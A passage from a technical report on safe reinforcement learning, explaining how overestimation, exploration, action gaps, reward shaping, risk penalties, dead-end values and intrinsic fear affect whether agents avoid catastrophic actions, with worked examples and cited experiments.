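An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the safe action is worth 10, a dangerous one is worth 9, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The dangerous action gets the higher estimate 24% of the time. With nine dangerous actions, each worth 9, at least one gets a higher estimate than the safe action about 66% of the time.

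The Bellman equation values each state by the highest estimate in the next one, so overestimates carry back to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds an average of δ at every step, the overestimate can build up to γδ/(1 − γ), which is 9δ at γ = 0.9 and 99δ at γ = 0.99. This wouldn't change the ranking of actions if the overestimate were equal for all of them, but it is larger in states with many similar actions, so a shortcut with many choices can look better than a safe road with only one.

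Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a choice between two moves. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Moving left is worse on average, but a Q-learning agent strongly favours it at first and still chooses it too often after 300 episodes.

Double Q-learning nearly eliminates the bias in this example. It learns two sets of estimates from separate data, uses one to choose the action with the highest estimate, and takes that action's value from the other. An overestimate in the first set is then unlikely to be repeated in the second.

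The bias is common in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 57 Atari games, and it overestimated its returns in all of them.

### Random actions and the size of the margin

An ε-greedy agent picks at random from all the actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it picks any given action at least 2.5% of the time. If one action is catastrophic, an agent that faces the choice 28 times has a better than even chance of taking it at least once. No penalty changes this, because the random choice doesn't depend on the estimates. To reduce the chance of catastrophe to one in a million per choice, the designer would have to lower ε to 0.000004.

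A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α is the temperature, so its mistakes become rarer as the margin m grows. With two actions, it slips at the same rate as the entropy-regularised robot at the fork, 1/(1 + e^(m/α)), which gives these requirements for version A at γ = 0.9:

| Acceptable rate of slips | Margin needed | Penalty needed at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
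| 1 in 100 | 4.6α | 21.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9α | 28.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8α | 48.3 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7α | 68.1 |

Estimation errors widen the required margin further. To keep slips below one in a million, the true margin must be at least 2e + 13.8α. With e = 1 and α = 1, the penalty for version A rises to about 54.

These rates apply to each decision. At a rate of one in a million, a robot that faces such a choice ten times a second would still make the wrong choice about once every 28 hours.

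In algorithms with an entropy bonus, such as SAC, only the ratio of the margin to the temperature α matters, so multiplying every reward and the penalty by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten.

The bonus can also raise the value of the shortcut itself. Suppose the nine states that follow the fork in version A each offer four equally good actions, while the safe road offers no choice. The robot then collects a bonus of up to α × ln 4 in each of those states. This adds about 7.6α to the value of the shortcut and about 22α to the threshold penalty.

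Designers who remove the randomness at deployment still face it during training, where they can lower ε or α in states near danger. This works only if the danger is detected while the agent can still prevent the catastrophe. Lowering ε or α also stops the agent from collecting evidence about the actions it no longer tries in those states, so if it has wrongly ranked a safe action below the others, it may never find out.

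### Two agents beside a cliff

In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, exploration can cause accidents even when the agent has learned the correct values. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17.

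Sutton and Barto compared two ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.1. Q-learning updates its estimates towards

R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

while SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, uses

R + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning therefore values a square as if the agent will make no more random moves. SARSA includes those moves in the value.

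Q-learning learned the route along the edge, and its exploratory actions sometimes took it over the edge. SARSA learned the longer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward during training.

On the shortest route, a wrong move can send the agent over the cliff from 11 squares: the start and the ten squares above the cliff. With a 2.5% chance of that move on each square, the agent falls on about 24% of its attempts. Because it has to start again after every fall, it loses about 32 points per episode to falls on average, while the route along the top row is only four moves longer.

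A larger penalty would not change Q-learning's route. The route is optimal for an agent that makes no random moves, so Q-learning would still learn it if the penalty for a fall were 10,000, and the average penalty from falls would rise to about 3,200 per episode. Estimation errors do not explain the falls, since the margin between walking along the edge and stepping off it is already around 100.

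SARSA's route depends on the agent's exploration rate, ε. Moving one row away from the edge adds two moves, which reduces the total reward by 2. Walking along the ten squares above the cliff reduces it by about 250ε on average, because the agent sometimes falls, so SARSA should prefer the edge once ε is below roughly 0.008. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually decreases, both SARSA and Q-learning end up with the optimal policy.

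Which agent is safer after training depends on whether the agents keep slipping once they stop exploring. Without wind, the slips stop, and Q-learning's route is safe and shorter. If gusts keep pushing the agent, as on the grid of Zhou and colleagues, the edge remains dangerous, but Q-learning's training also includes those gusts, so its values can account for them.

UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) has a smaller example, with a grid of six states and a penalty of 100 next to one of them. A SARSA agent that took its preferred action 80% of the time learned to make the safer first move. After 40 million updates, its action values ranged from 6.8 to 15.6, compared with 17.5 to 26.8 for Q-learning. SARSA's values are lower mostly because they account for the agent's own random moves.

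### How a large penalty can teach an agent to do nothing

SARSA's caution becomes a problem when there is no long way round. Suppose a robot earns 50 for a delivery and nothing for staying parked. To deliver, it must pass ten squares beside a drop, and it has a 2.5% chance of slipping off at each one. Ignoring discounting, it completes the trip with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. The trip is worth more than staying parked only if

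0.776 × 50 > 0.224 × P

which means that P must be below about 174. With a larger penalty, a robot that learns by SARSA does best to stay parked, even though it would complete every delivery safely if it stopped exploring.

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues sets no upper limit on the penalty, but an exploring agent needs one because it cannot rule out accidents. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the shortcut's rewards and the agent's errors, but small enough that the penalties from accidents do not outweigh the task's rewards. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no penalty works at that level of exploration.

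Reducing exploration usually helps more than reducing the penalty. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of a slip at each square drops to 0.25%, and the robot keeps delivering at any penalty up to about 1,970. Designers can also introduce the penalty after the agent has learned the task, as Leahy and colleagues did.

PPO and SAC can have this problem too, because they evaluate actions under the policy's own randomness. Q-learning with a separate value for every state and action avoids it in theory, because its target ignores future random moves. But with a neural network, a severe penalty at the edge can also lower the value estimates for safe squares nearby. If staying parked then has the highest estimate, the robot rarely moves and collects little data that could correct the estimates.

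### Updates that increase the action gap

A designer can change how the agent learns instead of increasing the penalty. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out that the ordinary Bellman equation assumes the agent takes a bad action once and behaves perfectly afterwards, so it understates the harm of taking that action repeatedly.

In one example, an agent can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1, but half the time it leads to a permanent bad state with a value of −2(1 + d)/γ, where d is a small positive number. Abstaining gives 0 and changes nothing. Eating once and then abstaining is worth −d, so the action gap is only d, and an estimate that is off by d can make the agent eat every time. Always eating is worth −d/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly twice as bad as eating once when γ is close to 1.

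The researchers' "consistent Bellman operator" calculates an action's value as if the agent repeats the action whenever it leaves the agent in the same state. This applies to Version B if the robot faces an identical choice after every step it survives. At γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1,200, the ordinary operator gives a margin of only 0.089. The consistent operator widens it to 0.88 with the same rewards, because it values the shortcut as if the robot stays on it until it crashes.

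A more general method, advantage learning, lowers the value of every action except the best one at each update:

new Q(s, a) = ordinary target − w × [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Here V(s) is the highest estimate in the state, and w is at least 0 and less than 1. With exact values, repeated updates multiply each gap by 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.9 makes it ten times as large. Bellemare and colleagues prove that if an update never exceeds the ordinary target and never subtracts more than w times the current gap from it, the best action keeps its correct value, worse actions stay worse, and no gap ends up smaller than before.

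These methods cannot replace a sufficient penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 in version B, the shortcut is the better choice, and the consistent operator would increase the shortcut's lead over the safe road about tenfold. The methods also don't correct persistent errors. If the agent underestimates the crash probability, the update feeds back both that error and the gap, so both grow. A larger gap helps more against errors that fluctuate between updates or come from reading values off a coarse grid.

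Bellemare and colleagues tested the coarse-grid case with a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal a kilometre away, with a decision every hundredth of a second. An agent using their operator learned to balance and reach the goal sooner than one using the ordinary operator, whose early policies circled forever. On 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 and worse on one. In a longer set of runs, the median improvement was 8.4%. In Space Invaders, advantage learning also produced larger gaps and lower, more realistic value estimates. The researchers suggest that larger gaps reduce the bias from taking a maximum, which is strongest when values are close together.

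Researchers still use gap-increasing updates. *Robust Iterative Value Conversion* (2024) uses one to make robots that run on low-power neurochips less sensitive to approximation errors. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) uses the theorem of Bellemare and colleagues to show that its own update has both properties as its entropy term shrinks to zero. But larger gaps may reduce exploration. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Schaul and colleagues, who found that frequent changes in the ranking of actions help deep networks explore. A designer may welcome less of this exploration near a cliff, but not in the rest of the task.

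Nagarajan and colleagues increase gaps by changing the network's last layer. The network produces a number for each action, and the last layer adds k times the average of these numbers to each one. With k = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become action values of 7 and 5. The network can then learn what the actions have in common separately from how they differ. This reduced DQN's overestimation in all 57 games and increased the gap relative to the average value in most of them. The researchers cannot yet fully explain either effect. Like the earlier Atari tests, theirs measured game scores, so neither set of results shows that larger gaps prevent catastrophes.

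### Making gaps more even

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the size of the gaps can matter less than how much they vary between states. They used a chain of 50 states with a reward of +1 at the left end and −1 at the right. Each action moved the agent the wrong way a quarter of the time. Moving left was always best, but agents that shared estimates between neighbouring states failed to learn this when the discount factor was low. Agents with a separate value for every state learned it at every discount factor.

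Small gaps between action values seemed the likely problem, so the researchers multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger. Performance hardly changed. It also hardly changed when they added 100 to every action value, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values. Scaling up the rewards probably made little difference because the errors grew with them. A designer should therefore not expect scaling up the whole reward function to make the ranking more reliable.

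Their explanation is that training keeps errors in action values at a similar size across states, while a low γ makes the gaps between those values differ by orders of magnitude. An error that is harmless near a reward can reverse the ranking of actions far from it. A delayed penalty creates gaps that vary in the same way.

Their method, logarithmic Q-learning, stores a transformed value:

f(x) = c × ln(x + γ^k) + d

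The constants c and d scale and shift the result, and k sets roughly how many steps away a reward can be before it becomes too small to represent. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 has a value of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on as it gets further away. The gaps between these values shrink with distance, but taking logarithms makes them equal.

Logarithms are undefined for negative numbers, so the method learns separate values for gains and losses and subtracts the losses from the gains before choosing an action. It also averages random outcomes partly on the ordinary scale, because averaging their logarithms would underestimate the true average. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges to the correct action values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning.

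*Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors by creating action gaps*, from Microsoft Research, presents its method as a remedy for uneven action gaps. The method solved the chain task at every discount factor tested. A version of DQN that used it also did well on 55 Atari games, and its best discount factor was 0.96 instead of 0.99. Much lower values, such as 0.5, brought no improvement. High discount factors remain common. For example, Wang and colleagues used 0.99 as their fixed baseline in 2026.

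The method is less convincing for delayed catastrophes. In the chain task, the gaps for losses remained uneven. The researchers argue that this matters little because avoiding a loss is usually a short-term problem, but in version A the robot must act ten steps before a loss to avoid it.

### Choosing rewards that increase the gap

A designer who knows which policy the agent should learn can choose rewards that make its actions stand out. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, do this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. It keeps every reward between −1 and 1 and maximises δ, subject to

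Q(s, intended action) ≥ Q(s, any other action) + δ

in every state. The condition must hold at the real discount factor and at a lower one, so that the right choice depends less on distant rewards.

The method was tested on a small grid with a goal and a square of lava, where the agent moved in an unintended direction 20% of the time. The original rewards were −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The program changed these to −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1, which makes the lava penalty larger relative to the other two rewards. Over 100,000 steps, the Q-learning agent's preferred action matched the intended one 88,364 times with the new rewards, compared with 83,666 times with the original ones.

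On a chain of 60 states, the smallest gap was 0.0024 when only the goal gave a reward, 0.0485 when every step had a penalty, and 0.0509 when the designer used both. Agents learned much faster with the two larger gaps. Giving every state its own reward helped only when the rewards were well chosen, and a version with a gap near zero did much worse.

The program needs the intended policy and a model of how the environment responds to actions, which many projects lack. The main experiments also used only Q-learning with a separate value for every state and action. Later work such as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) still treats reward design mainly as a way to speed up learning.

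The program also treats all mistakes alike, which is a drawback for safety because a harmless wrong turn can limit the gap as much as a step into lava. A designer could instead require a margin of 2e + 13.8α for catastrophic actions and a smaller one for other mistakes. Part of that margin can come from adjusting the task rewards. In version A, cutting the shortcut's reward from 2 to 1 per step widens the margin by 6.5, as much as adding 18.7 to the penalty.

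## Penalising the approach to a catastrophe

An agent learns slowly from a penalty that arrives only with the crash, because one-step learning algorithms pass the penalty back towards the decision one step at a time. Suppose the version A robot has trained without a penalty, using Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and values the shortcut at about 13. The designer then gives the crashed state a fixed value of −20, more than twice the size the threshold requires. The first crash lowers only the value of the last step before it. The second begins to lower the value of the step before that, and the estimate at the fork does not change until the tenth crash. At this learning rate, the robot crashes about 92 times before it values the shortcut below the safe road.

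If the designer applied the same discounted penalty, about 7, as soon as the robot entered the shortcut, six trips would be enough. Algorithms that replay stored experience or update several steps at once need fewer than 92 crashes, but they also learn faster when the signal comes soon after the decision. Designers therefore add rewards or penalties along the way. Some of these only speed up learning, while others change which action is best.

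### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards can never change the optimal policy. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be lower near danger and higher near the goal. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The theorem says that the optimal policies with the extra reward are exactly the optimal policies without it.

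The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path that starts in s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. After n steps only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left. The second part shrinks to nothing if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, and it is zero at the end of an episode if terminal states have a potential of 0. Every path from s₀ therefore has its return changed by the same amount, whatever the agent does:

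Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state. This changes neither the order of the actions nor the gaps between their values, so an agent with noisy estimates gets no extra room for error.

Suppose the designer of version A sets Φ to −10 on the shortcut and 0 everywhere else, including after the crash. The robot then loses 9 when it enters the shortcut, gains 1 for each further step there and gains 10 on the step into the crash. With discounting, these amounts add up to zero, so if there is no penalty for the crash itself, the shortcut is still worth 13.03 and the optimal robot still takes it. A robot in training might avoid the shortcut for a while because the loss comes first, but it returns once its value estimates at the fork take the later gains into account.

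When the penalty is already large enough, shaping can help a great deal. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With that potential and a penalty of 20, entering the shortcut would give an immediate reward of −3.95, the negative of the margin, and each step on the safe road would give 0, so the robot could learn the right choice from the next reward alone. A designer rarely knows the optimal values, but a rough guess can still give the robot some of this information earlier.

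The rule about terminal states is easy to break in code. If the crashed state keeps its potential of −10, the robot never gets the last 10 back. The shaping then acts as a real penalty of 10 at the crash, which lowers the shortcut's value to 9.54, and the robot avoids the shortcut. The designer might conclude that the shaping had made the robot safe, but the effect would disappear once someone fixed the bug.

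Ng and his coauthors also proved that for any extra reward that depends on the states and the action but does not have this form, there is some environment and task reward for which adding it makes the optimal policy wrong for the original task. Such a reward is therefore risky when the designer wants to keep the current optimal policy. But a designer who wants to stop the agent from taking a currently optimal action has to use one, because rewards that do have this form are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

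### Charging for predicted risk

The most direct signal of this kind is a charge for risk at every step. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability p that an action in a given state leads to an unsafe state. The agent then learns from the reward

r − λp

where λ sets the weight of the risk. Their reason is that a cost which appears only in the unsafe state gives the agent nothing to learn from on the way there.

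Safe examples for training the classifier are hard to identify, because a step that has not yet led to a crash may still do so. Zhang and Guo therefore compare steps from trajectories that ended badly with steps drawn from all trajectories, and never label a step as safe. If the classifier's output is F, Bayes' theorem gives p = F/(1 − F). They limit F to between 0 and 0.5 so that p cannot exceed 1.

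They also derive a lower bound for λ. Let H be the number of steps in a trajectory that ends in an unsafe state, and suppose the predicted risk rises in a straight line from p₀ at the first step to 1 at the end. It passes a chosen threshold η after about

T = H × (η − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

steps, rounded down. The best an unsafe trajectory can do is to earn r_max at every step, pay nothing for the first T steps and pay λη at each step after that. The worst a safe trajectory of the same length can do is to earn r_min throughout. The safe one is better if

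λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγ^T(1 − γ^(H−T))]

For version A with p₀ = 0, this gives a weight of 11.8 at η = 0.1, 5.4 at η = 0.5 and 18.7 at η = 0.9. The weight is larger at the two outer values because a low threshold counts only a small penalty per step, and a high one counts very few steps.

All three figures are higher than necessary. If the predicted risk rose in a straight line from zero, the exact threshold would be 1.27. If the classifier predicted at the fork that a crash was certain, p would be 1 from the first step, and any λ above 0.46 would keep the robot on the safe road. A better danger predictor therefore lets the designer use a smaller penalty.

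The bound can also be too low, because the proof compares trajectories of equal length and ignores the rewards the safe agent receives afterwards. This doesn't matter if all rewards are positive or zero. But if the designer subtracts 2 from every reward in version A and uses γ = 0.99, the safe road is worth −100, while a crash ends the losses. With risk rising linearly and η = 0.5, the bound on λ is 4.1, but the robot prefers the shortcut until λ exceeds about 23.7. A designer who uses negative step rewards has to include the safe agent's later losses in the calculation.

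Zhang and Guo tested the method on the same four simulated robots that Thomas and colleagues used. Their agent also stopped an episode whenever the predicted risk exceeded 0.9, and the algorithm raised λ when new crashes increased the bound. Their method did slightly worse than SMBPO, Thomas and colleagues' method, on the ant and the cheetah and better on the hopper and the humanoid, without needing a model of the environment. Both far outperformed two methods that adjust a penalty on a measured cost. The experiment does not establish how much of the improvement came from the reshaped reward, because it had three runs per task and used early stopping throughout.

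### Dead-end values that read as probabilities

Once a designer has a prediction of danger, adding it to the task reward is optional. Keeping the two apart avoids some odd results. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers an agent that pays for each step until it reaches a goal, and pays a penalty D if it enters a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. Take a state with a single action that costs ε(D + 1). The action reaches the goal with a small probability ε and a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is

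ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

so the agent would rather be in the dead end than in a state that still offers some hope. For every D there is a state like this, although in a particular task with known step costs a large enough D restores the sensible order. The paper's alternative is to compare policies first by their probability of reaching the goal, and to look at cost only when those probabilities are equal.

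In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) learn such a probability with ordinary reinforcement learning. They define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does, which is what this report calls an irrecoverable state. A separate learner receives a reward of −1 on a step that ends the episode in a bad outcome and 0 on every other step, with γ = 1. Its return is −1 if the episode ends badly and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is minus the probability of a bad outcome. If Q_D is the optimal action value for these rewards, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s.

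This reading requires a discount factor of 1. In version A, Q_D for the shortcut is then −1 whether the crash comes after ten steps or a thousand. At γ = 0.9, it would be about −0.39 for a crash on the tenth step, so a crash that is certain to happen would look like a 39% risk.

The researchers use the value to cap the probability π(s, a) with which a policy may choose each action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

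If an action has an 80% probability of leading to a dead end or an immediate bad end, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The policy may never choose an action that makes a bad end certain. The calculation does not use the task reward, so the designer does not have to work out how large a penalty must be to outweigh that reward.

The cap is much weaker against rare dangers. In version B, one step on the shortcut has Q_D = −0.001, because the robot can still return to the safe road. The cap therefore lets the robot choose the shortcut with probability 0.999 at every step, and a robot that does so will eventually crash. The cap can also be impossible to meet. If a state has two actions and each leads to a dead end 60% of the time, the caps add up to 0.8, but the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. In both cases a designer needs a further rule, such as always taking the action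 with the lowest risk when the caps cannot all hold.

Fatemi and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid where an agent in a dead end can wander for a random number of steps before it dies. They learned a second value, with a reward of +1 for a good end, to confirm which states were dead ends. Even before training had finished, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 on the two values separated dead ends from most other states.

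They then applied it to hospital records from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The data recorded each patient's condition every four hours for up to 72 hours, so an episode had at most about 18 steps, short enough to learn without discounting. Deaths were rare, so the researchers included in every batch of 64 training examples two from a separate store of the last steps before a death. Their stricter warning level flagged more than 12% of the treatments that patients received 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

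In theory a dead end has a value of exactly −1, but Fatemi and colleagues set the warning level at −0.25, so their networks' outputs cannot be taken as literal probabilities. The overestimation common in such networks also moves Q_D towards zero, so the method raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. Nor can anyone establish from the records that a different treatment would have saved a patient. The researchers present the flags as a prompt for a doctor's attention, and they had not checked them against another hospital's data.

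### Rewarding a safe arrival

Learning is harder with γ = 1 because the Bellman equation may have more than one solution. Suppose a robot can circle between two states forever and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a charging station. If it keeps circling, the undiscounted equation only requires the two states to have equal values, so estimates of 1 for both satisfy it even if the robot never reaches the station. A discount factor below 1 prevents this because each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

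*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses discounting for this reason in tasks where an agent must reach a target without failing first. The paper treats the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues after each step. A discounted danger value is then the probability of crashing before the episode ends at random. At γ = 0.9, the episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step, so an agent that would crash on the tenth step has about a 39% chance of getting that far.

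Yun and colleagues apply the idea to training a backup policy, which returns a vehicle to a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe. The reward is 1 for entering that region and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when the vehicle enters the region or fails. With a discount factor β, arriving safely after N steps has a value of β^N, and failing or never arriving has a value of 0. In an environment without randomness, the value is therefore above zero exactly when the policy gets the vehicle there safely, and it is highest for the policy that does so fastest.

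An agent trained this way gains nothing by postponing a failure it cannot prevent, because early and late failures are both worth 0. It therefore has no reason to take risks to delay such a failure, as Chen's agents did in declining environments. It also has no reason to make the failure less severe, so a designer who cares how a vehicle behaves in an unavoidable crash needs an additional objective.

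In an environment with randomness, which the guarantees of Yun and colleagues do not cover, a discount factor β that is too low can make the agent prefer a fast, risky route to a slow, safe one. Suppose one route is certain to arrive safely in 20 steps, and another has a 60% chance of arriving in 5 steps and otherwise fails. At β = 0.95, the safe route is worth 0.36 and the risky one 0.46. At β = 0.99, they are worth 0.82 and 0.57. The designer therefore has to choose β high enough that the agent prefers the safe route.

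In the simulated driving task, the measured size of the set of states from which the vehicle could recover was 0.33 with a backup policy trained on this value, compared with 0.23 with a hand-designed one. On the quadrotor, the share of relevant states that allowed a recovery rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling from 35.5% to 69.3%. The better backup also explains much of the method's low sideways error, which was 0.53 metres, compared with 0.97 metres with the hand-designed backup. The value is used only to train the backup policy, and the safety guarantee still comes from correcting each action.

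### Why an agent forgets a catastrophe it has learned to avoid

All the signals so far rely on the agent remembering what it has learned. An agent that stores a separate value for every state and action keeps each value until it updates that value again. But a neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so any update for one situation can change its output for others.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe a cycle. Early in training the agent crashes often, which keeps its value estimates for dangerous actions low. It learns to avoid those actions and stops crashing, so the old crashes gradually drop out of the replay buffer, the store of recent experience that most such agents train on. Without those examples to keep the estimates low, updates for other states change them until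 a dangerous action has the highest value again, and the agent takes it and crashes.

Keeping all past experience slows the cycle but does not stop it. Suppose a robot crashes 50 times early on and then trains safely until it has stored a million steps. If each update uses 32 steps drawn at random, a crash appears in about one update in 625, and less often as the robot stores more safe steps.

A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the network cannot learn from a penalty that is no longer in its data. In version B, a robot's stored value recovered because the robot tried the shortcut and survived, but a network can forget a danger without going near it. Random exploration also causes repeated crashes, and a separate experiment is needed to distinguish its effects from those of forgetting.

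Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of similar size, and gives a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past either end falls and dies. The best policy is to move right from positions below some point and left from positions above it. A DQN agent soon learned a good policy and stopped falling. With continued training, it began to move right from every position and fell again. The reward encourages this mistake because, in every safe example near the right edge, it increases further to the right.

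### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a danger model that has its own memory. The designer only needs to be able to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores its experience in the replay buffer as usual.
2. When a catastrophe occurs, the last k states before it go into a danger buffer. The number k is the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer, and so do states from stretches without a catastrophe.
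3. After each step, the danger model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. Its output F(s) is a number from 0 to 1.
4. The agent updates its action values towards a target that includes a charge for the danger of the next state.

With the discount factor written out, the new target is

R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

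The weight λ is the fear factor. If the next state is a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is R − λ. If an episode can also end in success, the code must subtract λ only for catastrophes. The researchers raise λ gradually from zero to its full value because applying a large fear factor from the start made training less stable.

Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep them all. Half of the danger model's training examples are therefore still states leading up to a catastrophe, even after the agent has been safe for a long time, so the model's output for those states stays high. This output lowers the agent's action values whenever the agent trains on steps near the danger.

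The even split also makes F(s) higher than the true probability. If danger states make up 1% of all experience, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 8%. The overestimate makes the agent more cautious, but it also means a designer cannot set λ with a formula that treats F(s) as a calibrated probability.

The fear penalty can change the optimal policy because it is not potential-based shaping: no later reward offsets it. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much task reward is lost as a result. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy that is optimal without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Then a policy that is optimal with the penalty receives at most λε less task reward per step than the original policy. This is because adding the penalty lowers the original policy's reward by at most λε per step. The new policy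 does at least as well with the penalty included, and removing the penalty can only increase its reward.

The bound's usefulness depends on both λ and ε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value the researchers used for Adventure Seeker, the same ε gives a limit of 0.4 per step, and once ε reaches 0.025 the agent could lose all its task reward and still be within the bound. The method is therefore poorly suited to tasks whose best policy must work close to danger. The theorem also limits only the loss of task reward and does not guarantee that the agent avoids the catastrophe.

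A second theorem covers mistakes in the danger model. The average loss they cause shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows, provided the examples come from the states the agent will visit. This condition is hard to meet during training because the agent visits different states as its policy changes, so the bound includes a further term to account for this.

### What the fear radius has to cover

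In Adventure Seeker, the researchers used a fear radius of 5 and raised the fear factor to its full value over 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game, while ordinary DQN agents kept falling. A radius of 5 was enough because the player has no momentum and can turn back at once.

In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, some agents trained with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. On the bad runs, the danger model gave a non-zero output only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. On the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual rise gave the agent more to learn from. They chose a radius of 20, and the agents then did far better than ordinary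 DQN, whose failures had reached a constant rate.

A radius that covers only irrecoverable states penalises the agent only when it can no longer prevent the crash. In principle, the Bellman equation still carries those penalties back to the last decision that could prevent it, as it does for a penalty at the crash itself, but intrinsic fear then loses most of its advantage. The radius should reach back at least to the first state after that decision, which in version A takes a radius of 9. A much larger radius would also mark the fork and the states before it as dangerous, which would lower the value of every route through them and increase the ε in the bound.

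Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of replaying catastrophes more often. This did no better than ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs some notion of a danger zone. Replaying catastrophes may teach the network only about the final step, for the same reason a short radius fails.

They then tested the method on three Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ordinary DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it scored higher but lost lives about as often as ordinary DQN.

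The researchers suggest that the Seaquest agent may have traded lives for points because doing so earned more reward overall. The settings make this plausible. Even with a perfect danger model, five steps of danger and the loss of a life subtract about 3 in total from the agent's reward, so a moderate extra reward could outweigh them. Intrinsic fear preserves the memory of a catastrophe, but the designer still has to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the reward for risking one.

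### Learning the danger before the first crash

Intrinsic fear cannot prevent the first catastrophes, because its danger buffer starts empty. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) fills a similar memory in advance by showing a network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching a fatal boundary and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. During training, the agent receives a negative reward whenever the similarity between its last few observations and the dangerous examples exceeds a threshold.

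The test was a simulated walk along a pavement to a goal, with a road alongside. Stepping into the road ended the episode without any penalty, and episodes lasted at most 150 steps. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with PPO as the learning algorithm:

| Fear signal | Episode length | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 ± 7.7 | – |
| Earlier method based on single images, always active | 60.8 ± 18.5 | 0.000 |
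| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | 0.001 |

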